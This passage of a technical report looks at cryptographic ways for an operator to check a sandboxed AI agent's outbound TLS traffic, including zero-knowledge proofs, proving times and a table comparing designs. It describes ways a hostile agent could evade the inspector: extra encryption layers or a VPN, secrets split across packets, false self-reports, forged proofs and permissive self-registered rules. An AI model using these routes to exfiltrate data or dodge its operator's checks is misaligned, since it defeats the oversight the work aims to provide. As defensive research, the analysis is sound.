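The security proof for the shortcut assumes the server is honest. A server run by an attacker might help the client cheat, although the two could more easily hide their traffic by agreeing on an extra layer of encryption. An operator would therefore still need a list of approved hosts.

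### Proving and checking times

Grubbs and colleagues timed their proofs on an eight-core cloud server. The first four rows of the table cover decryption of a 255-byte message, and the last two add a policy.

| What the client proves | Time to create the proof |
|---|---|
| Session key and decryption, without the shortcut | 94.0 seconds |
| Session key and decryption, with the shortcut | 16.5 seconds |
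| A later message on the same connection, AES cipher | 4.4 seconds |
| A later message on the same connection, ChaCha20 cipher | 1.4 seconds |
| A new connection carries HTTP/1.1 | 21.0 seconds |
| An encrypted DNS lookup is not for any of two million blocked names | 3.1 seconds |

Checking a proof took less than 5 milliseconds in every case, and each proof was 128 bytes long. The researchers built and timed the proof circuits but did not build a complete inspector.

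These times are far too long for most agents. An agent that opened 200 connections one after another, with a 21-second proof for each, would spend 70 minutes creating proofs. Gopalakrishna's connection gate would add less than four seconds to the same task, but it checks only destinations.

Whoever generates the proof parameters must also be trusted. According to Grubbs and colleagues, maliciously generated parameters could allow someone to forge proofs, though not to read the client's traffic. An operator should therefore generate them outside the sandbox and destroy any secret left over. If that secret leaked, an agent could use it to break the operator's rules, but nobody could use it to impersonate a website.

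APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) called the technique not yet fully practical but expressed optimism that it soon would be. In *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues (2024) then built the first complete system and made the technique much faster. They took advantage of how TLS 1.3 encrypts data. The cipher uses the session key and a message number to generate a random-looking pad, then combines the pad with the message *M* to produce the ciphertext *C* = pad ⊕ *M*, where ⊕ flips each message bit where the pad has a 1.

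The pad doesn't depend on the message, so the client can create it while idle and prove that it comes from the right key. Once the message is ready, the client has to prove only the remaining steps. This reduced the delay for a DNS lookup to under 300 milliseconds. Zombie also uses a proof system whose parameters need only public randomness, so setup leaves no secret to protect, but its proofs are much larger, at about 30 kilobytes.

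Zombie can remove the delay by forwarding each message immediately and requiring the proof soon afterwards. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable for a web filter, which can cut off a user who looks up a forbidden site. It is a poor choice for an agent that might send a stolen password, because the password fits in one packet and would already have been sent when the inspector found out.

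The inspector's capacity is another limit. By checking proofs in batches, Zombie's inspector handled 380 255-byte packets per second, or about 97 kilobytes per second. Searching text for patterns such as identity numbers took 1 to 2 milliseconds per byte. If the time grows in proportion to length, a one-megabyte text file would take 17 to 33 minutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system suits small packets that make up little of the traffic, such as DNS lookups and search queries. Zombie's policies also have to be public, and they apply to one packet at a time, so a secret split across two packets could escape notice.

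### Which designs suit an agent that may not cooperate

The table leaves out encryption that a program adds before TLS, which can hide data from an inspector in all of these designs.

| Design | Keys the inspector holds | What the inspector learns | What a dishonest client can do | Whether servers must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcTLS | Read or write keys for chosen parts of the connection | The contents of those parts | Put data in other parts, unless the inspector insists on reading everything | Yes |
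| maTLS | Its own certificate's key and the session keys on either side of it | Everything | Ignore the evidence about the inspector | Yes |
| ETS and NIST's bounded-lifetime keys | The server's Diffie–Hellman secret | Everything sent while the server uses that secret | Nothing further | Yes |
| NIST's exported session keys | One key per connection | Everything on those connections | Nothing further | Yes, to export the keys |
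| Zero-knowledge middlebox | None | Whether each message complies | Withhold the proof, which blocks its own message | No |

An operator could force even a hostile agent to use mcTLS or maTLS by refusing all other connections, but this would block nearly every website the agent needs. ETS and NIST's methods don't depend on the client, so they work well against a hostile agent, but only on the operator's own servers.

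A proof requirement is the only one of these that an operator could impose on traffic to GitHub without GitHub's help. The inspector doesn't need to trust anything in the sandbox, because it drops any message with a false or missing proof. If the client instead filtered its own requests, or reported afterwards what it sent, hostile code could send a forbidden request and a false report, and the inspector couldn't compare the two.

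Grubbs and colleagues wanted schools and internet providers to be able to filter traffic without spying on people, and they deliberately let determined users get around the filter with a VPN or another layer of encryption. They considered blocking every such route censorship. An agent's operator, however, would want to close those routes, so they should write a policy that lists what a request may contain instead of what it may not.

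The operator would also lose much of the benefit of interception. The inspector's log would show that a request complied, but not which file the agent asked for, so it would be of little help in investigating a leak. The real token would also have to be in the sandbox, as it does with capture at the TLS library.

These drawbacks matter less if the inspector isn't supposed to read the traffic. For example, a company that lets a contractor's agents work on its network might want to stop them from contacting certain services without seeing the contractor's code. Proofs would let it do that if they were fast enough.

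An operator who is entitled to read the traffic may not need a zero-knowledge proof. Because the session key depends on *a*, the agent's software could more simply give the inspector the secret *a* for each connection. The inspector would check that *g^a* matches the key share in the ClientHello, derive the session keys and decrypt the traffic. If the software gave a false *a*, the check would fail and the inspector could block the connection. This would require no interception root and no change to GitHub, and the check would take a tiny fraction of a second.

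Grubbs and colleagues don't propose this, because they aimed to keep traffic private. It would require every program in the sandbox to use a TLS library that exports its secret, and programs without one would fail to connect. The inspector would also have to refuse resumed sessions or keep track of the earlier secrets that those sessions' keys depend on. Until somebody builds and tests this design, it remains an inference from the mathematics.

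### Proofs in systems built for agents

Nobody appears to have published a deployment of any of these protocols for AI agents, or a test of them on an agent's web traffic. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use zero-knowledge proofs with agents, but for other purposes.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a way for an agent to prove what a website sent it. The agent records the TLS connection and proves that the server's certificate was valid and that the reply contained particular data, without revealing the rest. This could show that an agent received a specific answer from a model provider, but it doesn't restrict what the agent sends.

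In *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), an agent proves that an action it is about to take complies with a policy, for example that the data it wants to log is classified as "unclassified" or "internal". Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, criticises earlier proposals for enforcing agents' policies with cryptography because they took their proving times from simulations.

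Gopalakrishna's own system, which is separate from the connection gate, lets one agent prove to another a fact about private data. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a customer's order is below a limit without revealing the amount. Creating the proof takes 6.2 milliseconds and checking it takes 1.0 millisecond. Even the quickest proof in Grubbs and colleagues' tests took over 200 times as long to create, partly because its circuit had to decrypt a message, while Gopalakrishna's only compares a number with a limit.

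The gateway that checks these proofs refuses any governed action without one. Gopalakrishna explains that "no proof system constrains an endpoint that remains reachable without one". The same is true of a zero-knowledge inspector if the sandbox has another route to the internet. The gateway also accepts only rules signed with a key that the agents don't have. Otherwise, a compromised agent could register a limit so high that every order would pass.

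The proof is fast, but it shows only that some number the agent committed to is below the limit, not that this number is the amount in the company's records. Gopalakrishna proposes having a known program read the amount inside protected hardware and attest to it, but has tested this only with a simulated hardware authority. A proof about TLS traffic doesn't have this gap, because the handshake with GitHub ties the proof to the message that GitHub will decrypt.
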